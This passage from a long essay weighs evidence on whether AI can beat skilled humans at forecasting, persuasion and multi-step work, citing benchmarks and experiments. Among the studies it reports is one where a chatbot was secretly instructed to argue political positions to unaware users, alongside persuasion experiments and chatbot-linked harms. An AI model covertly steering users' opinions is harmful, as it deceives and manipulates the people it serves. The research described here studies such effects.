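ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters on a larger set of questions. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets, where people bet on events. On its index, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and always right scores 100. The index is 100 × (1 − √B), where *B* is the Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. In October 2026 Harford gave scores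 of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for an ordinary person. Ordinary AI models scored a little over 61.

These numbers don't measure how much room for improvement is left. The gap between 68.9 and 100 includes the irreducible error, so the ceiling could be 70 or 85.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41% of the time. On market questions alone, it ranked slightly ahead of them. *AIA Forecaster* had already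 reported parity for another system in November 2025.

The main weakness is that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, on different questions from those the newest systems answered. The institute adjusts for difficulty but warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked mostly alone, although research shows that teams do better, and hardly updated their forecasts. Both objections are sound, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The Metaculus comparison avoids these problems by giving a team of Pros the same questions at about the same time, and it also shows the two sides nearly level.

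Forecasters on ForecastBench also see the market price for each market question, so an AI that repeated the price would look quite skilled. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) calculates that such an AI would score about 70.9 on these questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

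ForecastBench's own basic models scored 68.1 on market questions when given the market prices and 51.5 without them, which is barely better than always answering 50%. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) also found that leading models added almost nothing to the price, and that newer and larger models added no more than older ones, whereas superforecasters added a good deal. Only a few specialised systems have therefore reached parity. Much of the other models' apparent skill on market questions comes from the people betting in those markets.

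### Claims of trading profits

If an AI system could predict events better than the market, its owner could get rich. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander wrote that one forecasting company's founder said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder told him their system had beaten the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed them but gave no trading records, and both founders have forecasts to sell. We are also more likely to hear from people whose systems made money than from those whose systems lost it.

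Even if the Kalshi story is accurate, the AI need not have forecast far better than humans can. Suppose it made even-money bets that it won 55% of the time and staked a tenth of its money on each. Its money would typically grow by about 0.5% per bet, so 2,200 bets, or about ten a day for seven months, could turn $35 into $2 million. Alexander points out that a human bettor might spend hours finding one mispriced market, while an AI can bet on hundreds every week. The founder admitted that his system could not do the same with a larger sum, because it had already taken most of the easy money.

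The Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of American interest-rate decisions with the market's. According to Good Judgment, the AI did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its own forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they were correctly certain of a cut, while the market put the chance at a little over 90%. But a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of only 0.0064, where 0 is perfect, so certainty improved their score very little.

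### Errors people could have avoided

Good forecasters have made errors about AI progress that we can't blame on chance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Random events would have made some forecasts too high and others too low. When forecasts are repeatedly wrong in the same direction, forecasters could have done better with the information they had.

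AI forecasters can miss the same developments that human forecasters miss. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but Alexander says the same underestimate has recurred every year.

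In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions about AI from 2021. The technical predictions mostly came true, but those about politics and culture mostly did not. Technical progress often follows a steady trend that a forecaster can extend, while politics rarely does. The irreducible error may therefore be larger in politics, though a forecaster who did badly there may also have used the wrong method.

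### A ceiling or a rising curve

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since no AI system has shown a clear lead over a team of trained forecasters. But we would expect parity at this point whether or not they are right. AI will level off at about human accuracy if people are near the ceiling, but it will also match them briefly before passing them if the ceiling is much higher.

Language models caught up with human superforecasters quickly, but that does not by itself show whether they will go much further, since progress could stop suddenly at the human level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that the best models' Brier scores had improved by 0.015 in the year to October 2025, when superforecasters were still 0.017 ahead. The institute expected parity in November 2026, and it came a little sooner. *How well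 can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that the statistician Nate Silver had expected parity to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen had correctly expected it to take only one or two.

Some evidence suggests that AI forecasters have room to improve. In spring 2026 Metaculus tested two versions of each of eight models, and the version that reasoned more before answering did better in all eight pairs. But these bots were weaker than the Pros, so the gains may only have brought them closer to the human level. De Neufville, who works with Preseen and so has a stake in AI forecasting, lists flaws that look easy to fix, such as AI systems' inability to open some web pages. Fixing them should improve the forecasts, though nobody knows by how much.

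De Neufville's account of how the systems work is a better reason to expect them to outperform human forecasters. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville thinks an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He used to believe that forecasting depended mainly on judgement, which machines lacked, but now thinks people often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long. If so, a system that reads everything relevant could move events from the 70% group into the 95% and 45% groups. It is unknown how often such evidence exists for political events.

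If AI kept improving by 0.015 a year for two years after parity, it would be 0.03 ahead of the superforecasters, nearly twice the lead they had over AI in October 2025. That lead would be meaningful, and if it held for political questions and against teams, the prediction would be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, which would provide a fairer starting point. Alexander expects a good indication by July 2027 and a decisive answer by July 2028.

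A plateau would be harder to interpret. If AI systems stayed level with the Pros for several years while improving greatly at other kinds of reasoning, a ceiling on forecasting accuracy would become the most likely explanation. But people and machines read the same news and look at the same market prices, so they might also share the same blind spots. A long plateau isn't always a ceiling, since professional Go players stayed at one level for more than six decades and then improved once they saw better play.

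One way to check a plateau is to average the forecasts of equally good forecasters who disagree. If two forecasters give an event probabilities *f*₁ and *f*₂, the Brier score of their average is lower than the average of their scores by exactly

((f₁ − f₂)/2)²

whatever happens. If the Pros and the bots typically differed by 20 percentage points, averaging would lower the score by 0.01, and both teams would have to be at least that far from the floor. If they hardly ever differed, averaging would gain nothing, and they might be at the floor or might be making the same mistakes.

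The answer may also depend on the kind of forecasting question. Decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they chose a particular policy. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander that the systems were improving but probably still behind top superforecasters.

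The institute studies these questions with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on as often as they like. The same method could measure irreducible error. If one side won 700 of 1,000 games from the same position, its chance of winning would be about 70%, and the lowest possible average Brier score for someone who knew the position would be about 0.21. Researchers could then ask people and AI systems to forecast the result and compare their scores with that minimum. Nobody can replay a real election, but the experiment would show whether skilled human forecasters come close to the limit in a complicated simulated world.

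## Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's two main examples are political forecasting and persuasion. In their essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". As with forecasting, the trained humans include teams of people with simple tools.

The condition about self-interest makes the prediction much narrower. It covers persuading someone to send their savings to a stranger, but not changing their mind about the monarchy, since they lose nothing by doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that safety tests overlook this distinction. In a Google DeepMind study, for example, researchers asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, or whether they would donate a £20 bonus to charity, which some people would do without any persuasion.

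An AI could therefore beat every human at changing opinions without refuting the prediction. But experiments on opinions are relevant to the broader claim that people are already close to the limit of persuasion.

### Why listeners might set a limit

Persuasion depends on another person, who can refuse to listen or refuse to agree. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. If a campaign reaches 10% of voters and persuades 5% of them, it gains 0.5% of the vote. With the same reach, even an argument that convinced everyone who heard it would gain at most 10%.

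Listeners also have their own beliefs, and they hear from friends, newspapers and the other side. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Alexander Coppock and colleagues reported in 2020 that television advertisements for presidential candidates had small effects regardless of the message or viewer. If the best advertisements are hardly more effective than the worst, a superintelligence might not be able to write much more effective ones.

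However, all those advertisements were short, made by people and the same for every viewer. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading AI models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

People have an extra reason to resist requests to act against their own interest, because they will lose something if they give in. Yet fraudsters take money from people every day, so this resistance has limits. Nobody has measured how far a persuader could surpass the best fraudster.

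### Larger models and better training

If persuasion has a low ceiling, AI models should soon stop getting more persuasive as they become more capable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested for this pattern in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The study measured their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared it with that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

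Across all the models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion. The returns are logarithmic, as in Felten's chess example, and at that rate ten more points would take about two million times the computing power. Among models that AI companies had trained for conversation using their own methods, the researchers found no reliable effect of size (0.3 points per tenfold increase, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 1.9).

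Returns seem to fall faster still when a model writes a single message instead of holding a conversation. In another 2025 study, Hackenburg and a different team estimated that a model far larger than any they tested would gain less than one point. The larger models' advantage came mostly from writing coherent messages that stayed on the subject, so making a model larger helps little once it can do that.

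Training and instructions mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, differed by 3.5 points although they were thought to be equally large. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change the listener's mind most. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.6 points to the companies' models.

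The most effective instruction was to give facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Psychological techniques such as appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, and adapting the argument to the individual added less than one point. Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found little benefit from tailored messages. But they also found that a conversation was not much more persuasive than one generic message, whereas in the British experiments it was 41% to 52% more persuasive.

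These results suggest a low marginal return to general intelligence, since a small model with the right training can match a much larger one. They don't show that people are near the limit, because none of the persuaders were human.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments. The 6,923 listeners held text conversations with a person or an AI without being told which. The first three experiments used ten British policy questions, such as whether to raise the state pension age.

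The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten questions themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Another group was the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

The table below gives the average change in opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

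| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. A conversation of this kind can therefore move opinion at least that far, so the debaters achieved at most about two-thirds of what was possible. The best individual debater was about 4 points below the AI average.

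The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their gain was too small to distinguish from chance, although Go professionals improved after studying stronger play.

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.4 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 17.2 pence, nearly three times as much. A November 2026 revision of the paper gives 6.6 and 21.3 pence. The ratio is uncertain, because the interval for the canvassers' effect in the first version ran from zero to 12.8 pence. The AI's lead of 10.8 pence is better established, with an interval of 6.4 to 15.1 pence. Canvassers usually talk to people face to face, though, and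 they could not use their voice or manner in a text chat.

The effects on opinion shrank substantially within months for both human and AI persuaders. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers offered the listeners another £1 and could no longer detect any effect on giving.

### Speed or better judgement

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and held its messages to about the same length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

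The researchers think speed helps because it lets the AI include more facts. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when restricted, and groups that made more claims were generally more persuasive. But the number of facts can't be the whole explanation. By the paper's figures, the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation and still did as well as the restricted AI, so each of their claims was apparently more persuasive.

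Narayanan and Kapoor consider human slowness irrelevant in most areas, since few tasks need fast reactions or long calculations. Here it seems to explain most of the gap between the debaters and the AI. But when the AI had no more time or words than the debaters, it did no better than they did. This could be because skilled people already persuade nearly as well as possible in fifty words. It could also be that the models of early 2026 happened to have reached the debaters' level and later ones will surpass it, as with the forecasting programs.

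The experiment's rules may have increased the human disadvantage. Nobody could copy and paste, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for an answer. These restrictions kept out AI-written text, but they also prevented people from pasting in prepared paragraphs. A team of debaters with a file of such paragraphs could send much longer replies much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers teams with simple tools, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues tested only individuals without such tools.

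### Persuasion in everyday use

In all these experiments, people had agreed to take part in a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied an AI that had to find its own opportunities to persuade people. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

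After eight weeks, the secret arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, whose chatbot had not been told to argue secretly, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved it by 0.36. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret arguments would have changed about 1% of the votes and the open conversation about 21%. The interval for the 1% estimate runs from −1.6% to 3.7%, so the secret arguments may have had no effect.

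Part of the explanation is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants in that group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even participants who did see an argument changed their views by only an estimated 0.07 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were short, typically 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one, and participants who saw more of them did not change their minds more.

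The timing of the measurements also favoured the open conversation, because people answered immediately after it. Among participants who had an opening for the secret argument within a day of the final survey, the effect was about 0.1 standard deviations. That is still much smaller than 0.36, and these participants may differ from the rest in other ways.

A more intelligent chatbot might find better openings, but it could not make people want to talk about basic income. Their attention is a complementary input, like pupils' practice time. Raising the subject more often would also put users off, since even with this restrained approach they rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that secretly tried to influence its users would therefore risk losing them.

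The experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether people are better at this kind of influence. But it shows that a large advantage in a paid conversation can nearly disappear in ordinary life. Velez and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

### Acting against one's own interest

The expert experiments are strong evidence that trained individuals are not near the limit of persuasion in text conversations. They only partly test the exact prediction, because a person who gives 20 pence to a children's charity has less money but may be glad to have given it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to donations as a test.

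Schoenegger, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, paid people for correct quiz answers while a person or an AI tried to steer them towards right or wrong ones. The AI was more successful in both directions, and people it steered towards wrong answers earned less. But the human persuaders were paid volunteers, not trained professionals. The quiz-takers also thought they were choosing the answer that would earn them money. Misleading someone about a fact is probably easier than getting them to accept a loss they can see, though much fraud relies on misleading people about facts.

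The essay *ai is not normal technology*, written before the study of expert persuaders, argues that events were already falsifying the prediction. It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 usually won debates against people when it had personal information about its opponent. It also cites suicides after long conversations with chatbots, and a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II after talking to one. The listeners in the debates had nothing at stake. The other cases involve terrible harm, but it is hard to know how much the chatbot contributed to each. People have also talked others into violence and suicide, so these cases would count against the prediction only if they showed that AI does this more effectively than a trained human could.

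Narayanan and Kapoor's selection of their most important essays, which runs to August 2026, includes none devoted to persuasion. The list is not complete, and they may answer the new evidence in the book they are expanding from their original essay. The original leaves room to discount human persuaders' limited patience, and they might discount slow typing too. That would preserve their claim about skill, but a fraudster choosing between an AI and a room of human callers would care about results.

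Researchers could test the prediction more directly by giving participants £50 and telling them truthfully that they would get nothing in return for handing it over. An AI would try to persuade some participants to give up the money, and a team of experienced salespeople with prepared text would try to persuade the rest. A large lead for the AI would refute the prediction. If hardly anyone paid either of them, the prediction would hold, but the reason would be that the listeners' resistance made the task too hard for both.

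## When a small improvement has large effects

Persuading just one voter in a hundred to switch can decide a close election. So even if people already do a task almost as well as possible, the remaining improvement may matter a great deal. Small gains can multiply over a long series of steps or decide a contest. They can also help people who now get much worse service than the best available, or make it possible to solve new problems.

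### Chains of steps

Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such jobs (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, the worker will finish 90% of them. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula. If *p* is the chance of getting each step right, the longest job a worker can finish with probability *s* has about

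H = ln(s)/ln(p)

steps. The table below uses *s* = 0.5.

| Success per step | Success on a 100-step job | Longest job with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Each tenfold cut in mistakes makes the longest manageable job about ten times as long. For a job of fixed length, however, the gains soon become small. Raising the reliability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% increases the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake only from about 90% to 99%, so the extra reliability is valuable mainly for longer jobs.

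Sinha and colleagues tested AI models on a task that needed no planning. The models received a list of words, each with a number, and had to keep a running total as the researchers named one word after another. Most models almost always got the first step right, but even the best in this experiment had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth step. Larger models kept the total correct for more steps, although they had hardly any room to do better on the first step.

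In another test, the models had to add up many numbers in a single answer. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% success, and the next best model could handle 432. If the steps were independent, these results would correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step. A hundred separate questions would be too few to distinguish the two models, yet GPT-5 could do a job five times as long. The experiment is evidence of how reliability multiplies over many steps rather than of a useful skill, since a spreadsheet would do the addition better than either model.

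In real work, some steps are more reliable than others and some mistakes get corrected, but the formula leaves out both. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 attempts by AI systems at programming, computer use and scientific data analysis. After a first mistake, the systems still solved the task in 30.5% of cases, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. A wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong.

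Checking work can therefore improve reliability as much as doing the work better. If a second worker finds and fixes nine mistakes in ten, steps that were 99% reliable become 99.9% reliable. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to locate mistakes, then used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on one set of computer tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of programming tasks. People already rely on checks such as pilots' checklists and second signatures on prescriptions. A machine that makes fewer mistakes than a lone worker may therefore have a much smaller advantage over a well-organised team whose members check each other's work.

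Failure rates in longer and more realistic tasks are hard to estimate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an AI agent's risk of failure is the same for every minute of that time. The longest tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time would then be about a third as long as the longest it completes 50% of the time. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long.

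In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the proposal and concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task continues. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the data don't establish this either. If some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, the risk will seem to fall with length even when it is constant within each task, because most successes on long tasks will come from the easier ones. In Zhao's experiments, two models did the same opening steps less accurately when the whole task was twice as long.

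The uncertainty is largest at high reliability, which much useful work requires. Ord notes that two formulas fit METR's data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 on how long a task AI can complete with 99% success. Benchmarks may also overstate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks completed with 80% success, the estimated length was 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. The chain argument is sound, but a model's score on short, tidy questions is a poor guide to how long a task it can complete reliably.

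In some manufacturing, nearly every step must succeed for the product to work. An advanced computer chip goes through more than a thousand processing steps, and many defects are impossible to repair. With exactly a thousand independent steps, raising the reliability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise the share of working chips from 37% to 90%. A joiner who cuts a board too short can usually take another, so the same improvement in accuracy would save some wood and time but would not double the number of finished drawers.

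Teaching is somewhere in between. If pupils had to understand each of 20 topics to follow the next, and had a 95% chance of understanding each one, only 36% would understand them all. With a 99% chance, 82% would. In practice, teachers return to earlier topics, and pupils can often follow a lesson despite a gap. A tutor that found gaps early would still help somewhat, particularly in mathematics, where later topics depend heavily on earlier ones.

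### Contests

In a contest, whoever does better wins, however small the difference. Repetition makes a small advantage more reliable. A side with a 55% chance of winning each independent round will win a majority of 101 rounds about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 rounds about 99.9% of the time. If its chance of winning each round were only 51%, it would win a majority of 101 rounds about 58% of the time.

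These figures don't hold if the outcomes of the rounds share a cause or if the loser adapts. A lawyer with a slightly better argument may win most of a hundred separate cases, but if one ruling decides them all, the advantage counts only once. An election is also a single round, however many people vote in it.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, uses contests as part of a wider argument. It disputes every step of Naam's older argument that many important problems become much harder as they grow, so a more intelligent machine could solve only slightly larger ones, which would bring slightly larger rewards and have little effect in the long run.

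Gwern points out that theories of how difficulty grows leave out constant factors. Two systems can face the same growth in difficulty while one works a thousand times as fast. How much this helps depends on the problem. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, the faster system can solve problems about 32 times as large in the same time. That is a much bigger gain than the ten extra discs the same speedup allows in the Tower of Hanoi.

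Gwern also argues that a small advantage can bring a large reward. Runners win races by fractions of a second, and an investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% will have 32% more money after 30 years. A shipping company that removes the last 1 or 2% of waste from its routes may gain a great deal, because its profits are only a few per cent of its revenue.

Suppose a delivery firm takes in $100 million a year and spends $60 million on transport and $37 million on everything else. If better routes can cut its transport costs by no more than 2%, the most it can save is $1.2 million, but that would raise its profit from $3 million to $4.2 million, or by 40%.

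Small advantages can accumulate too. Gwern calculates that a chess program with a 94% chance of winning each game against Magnus Carlsen would win about 99.8% of five-game matches, ignoring draws. Gwern adds that many achievements depend on several factors multiplied together, such as a scientist's motivation, intelligence and creativity. A 10% improvement in each of five factors would raise their product by 61%. But intelligence improves only some of those factors, and a scientist who is waiting for cells to grow gains little from improving them.

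Grace agrees that competition leaves plenty of room to outperform people. She expects the same in three other kinds of task: those where progress is limited by thinking speed and finishing twice as fast is twice as good, those where theory suggests that the best possible result is far better than anything yet seen, and those where people use very inefficient methods. Her example of the last kind is mental arithmetic, which is hard for people because they can hold only a few digits in mind. She also suspects that she uses intuitions meant for water to think about economics.

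But Grace adds that if all sides in a competition improve, nobody may end up better off. She imagines superb AI prosecutors facing equally good AI defence lawyers, with trials ending much as they do now, and much better advertisements shown to audiences that have learned to resist them. A superintelligence could beat any human in such a contest and still gain no more than a human winner does now.

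If the delivery firm's rivals buy the same software, competition will probably push prices down until profits return to about $3 million. Most of the $1.2 million then goes to customers, who save about 1.2% of what they spend. The owner keeps the 40% gain only while the firm is ahead, and the lasting benefit is about as small as the improvement in routes. In a lawsuit over a fixed sum, there isn't even that benefit, because one side can gain only what the other loses.

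In crafts and teaching, a small improvement can have large effects mainly because people are competing. A cabinetmaker whose drawers are slightly better might take most of a rival's orders, but the customers would get only slightly better drawers. A tutor could help one pupil win a scholarship by a single mark. If every applicant had the same tutor, the number of scholarships would not change, though the applicants might all have learned something.

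### Raising typical practice to the level of the best

Most people do not work as well as the best in their field. A machine that only matched the best might therefore improve most work if everyone could use it.

The gap is unusually well documented in surgery. For *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues asked 20 surgeons in Michigan for a video of themselves doing a gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing who was operating. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the ratings with the records of 10,343 patients, adjusting for differences in patients' risk.

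| Outcome | Highest-rated quarter of surgeons | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| Deaths | 0.05% | 0.26% |
| Further operations | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Readmissions to hospital | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| Length of operation | 98 minutes | 137 minutes |

If the lowest-rated surgeons had matched the highest-rated ones, they would have avoided about 93 complications per 1,000 patients. Making the highest-rated surgeons perfect could avoid at most 52 per 1,000. Raising the weakest surgeons to the best existing standard would therefore reduce complication rates more than perfecting the best surgeons.

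This calculation assumes that the difference in skill caused the difference in complications, which the study could not prove. Each quarter contained only five surgeons, and each surgeon chose which video was rated. Surgeons with low ratings also had less practice, doing about 53 bypasses a year compared with about 157 for those with high ratings, according to *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety*. Hospitals matter as well. AHRQ PSNet's *Safety culture and complications after bariatric surgery* describes a survey of 22 Michigan hospitals in which complications tended to be most common where nurses thought teamwork was poor.

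Skill also matters more for some results than for others. A year after a bypass, patients of the highest- and lowest-rated surgeons had lost about the same share of their excess weight, 67% and 69%. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* reports that ratings for the bypass did not predict complications in sleeve gastrectomy, a simpler operation, where the rates were 5.7% for the top group and 5.5% for the bottom group. A letter to the journal, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), warned that the original result might not apply to other kinds of surgery. But *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* later found that more skilled surgeons also had better results in kidney operations.

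AI advice could close such a gap only if the weaker surgeons were making mistakes that advice can correct, such as choosing the wrong place to cut. Surgeons whose stitching is unsteady need more practice, or a robot to do the stitching. Developers would also need many recordings of operations linked to patients' later outcomes, because the operation that looks most elegant is not always the safest. The hospital would also have to be able to act on the advice, which is harder when the team works badly together.

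Sending more patients to the best surgeons is one way to narrow the gap without AI. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that Birkmeyer recommended coaching by other surgeons but thought that "variation in surgical skill and outcomes may never be eliminated". AI would have an advantage over a human coach if copies of one good system could assist in thousands of operating theatres at once. The system wouldn't need to be more capable than the best surgeon to have this advantage.

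The cheap AI tutors in the GRE trial and the scripted lessons in Kenya suggest that this mechanism applies strongly to teaching. Among crafts, it applies more to work that must be done locally than to products that can be shipped. Factories can sell well-made forks to anyone, so most diners already benefit from good fork-making, but an old roof has to be repaired on site, so the customer depends on the local roofer's skill.

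### Better answers or more problems solved

One argument for diminishing returns uses insurance as an example. Suppose a customer will pay $100,000 for a policy that pays out $1 million after an accident. If the insurer is 90% sure there will be no accident, the expected payout is $100,000 and the expected profit is zero. At 99% certainty, the expected payout falls to $10,000 and the profit rises to $90,000. Going to 99.9% adds only $9,000, and going to 99.99% adds $900. Each step removes nine-tenths of the remaining uncertainty but adds only a tenth as much profit as the step before.

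The arithmetic is right for the insurer's policy. But in the chain of steps, each of the same improvements in certainty made the longest manageable job ten times as long. So whether better prediction has diminishing returns depends on how it is used.

Another reply is that a more capable reasoner also succeeds at different problems. Terence Tao and an ordinary mathematics student would both get full marks on a children's counting test. The test has no questions on which Tao's extra ability could help, so the equal scores don't show that this ability is worthless.

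Psychologists who design tests describe this with curves. In a simple version, the chance of solving a problem is

p = 1/(1 + 10^(d − a))

where *a* is the solver's ability and *d* is the problem's difficulty. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. Two units raise the chance on an easy problem from 99% to 99.99%, a gain of about one percentage point. The same two units raise the chance on a hard problem from 1% to 50%, and two more raise it to 99%. As the gains on one problem run out, those on a harder one begin.

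A small improvement in ability can also have a large effect when an attempt that nearly succeeds is worth much less than one that does. Slightly worse engineers may build a rocket that explodes instead of one that reaches the moon and brings back rock. Likewise, a nearly correct mathematical proof may prove nothing.

This reply does not apply to the insurer, whose gains on the same policy still shrink. The disagreement is then about whether enough valuable problems are only slightly too hard for humans, and whether solving them takes more intelligence. No forecaster, however able, can make a forecast that depends on facts nobody has collected. Solving a famous problem may also have little practical value, as with the matrix multiplication algorithms that are faster only on matrices too large to occur in practice.

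Ability also does not rise equally on all problems, so the single number *a* is a simplification. In METR's tests of November 2026, AI kept improving quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

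In crafts and teaching, the new problems are easy to miss because the usual measures don't cover them. Measuring the flatness of plate glass, for example, didn't capture the cost of grinding it. Similarly, a better tutor may barely improve the spelling of a class that already gets 19 words out of 20 right, but still teach a child to read when every method the school has tried has failed.

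## The case for much larger cognitive advantages

Most estimates of how much a practice could improve come from comparing people with one another. If the best teachers get only slightly better results than average ones, for example, we conclude that teaching can't improve much. People who expect more from superintelligence object that all those teachers have much the same kind of brain. A mind far outside the human range might use methods that nobody in the practice has considered, and comparing humans can't show how well those methods would work.

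### Options nobody has considered

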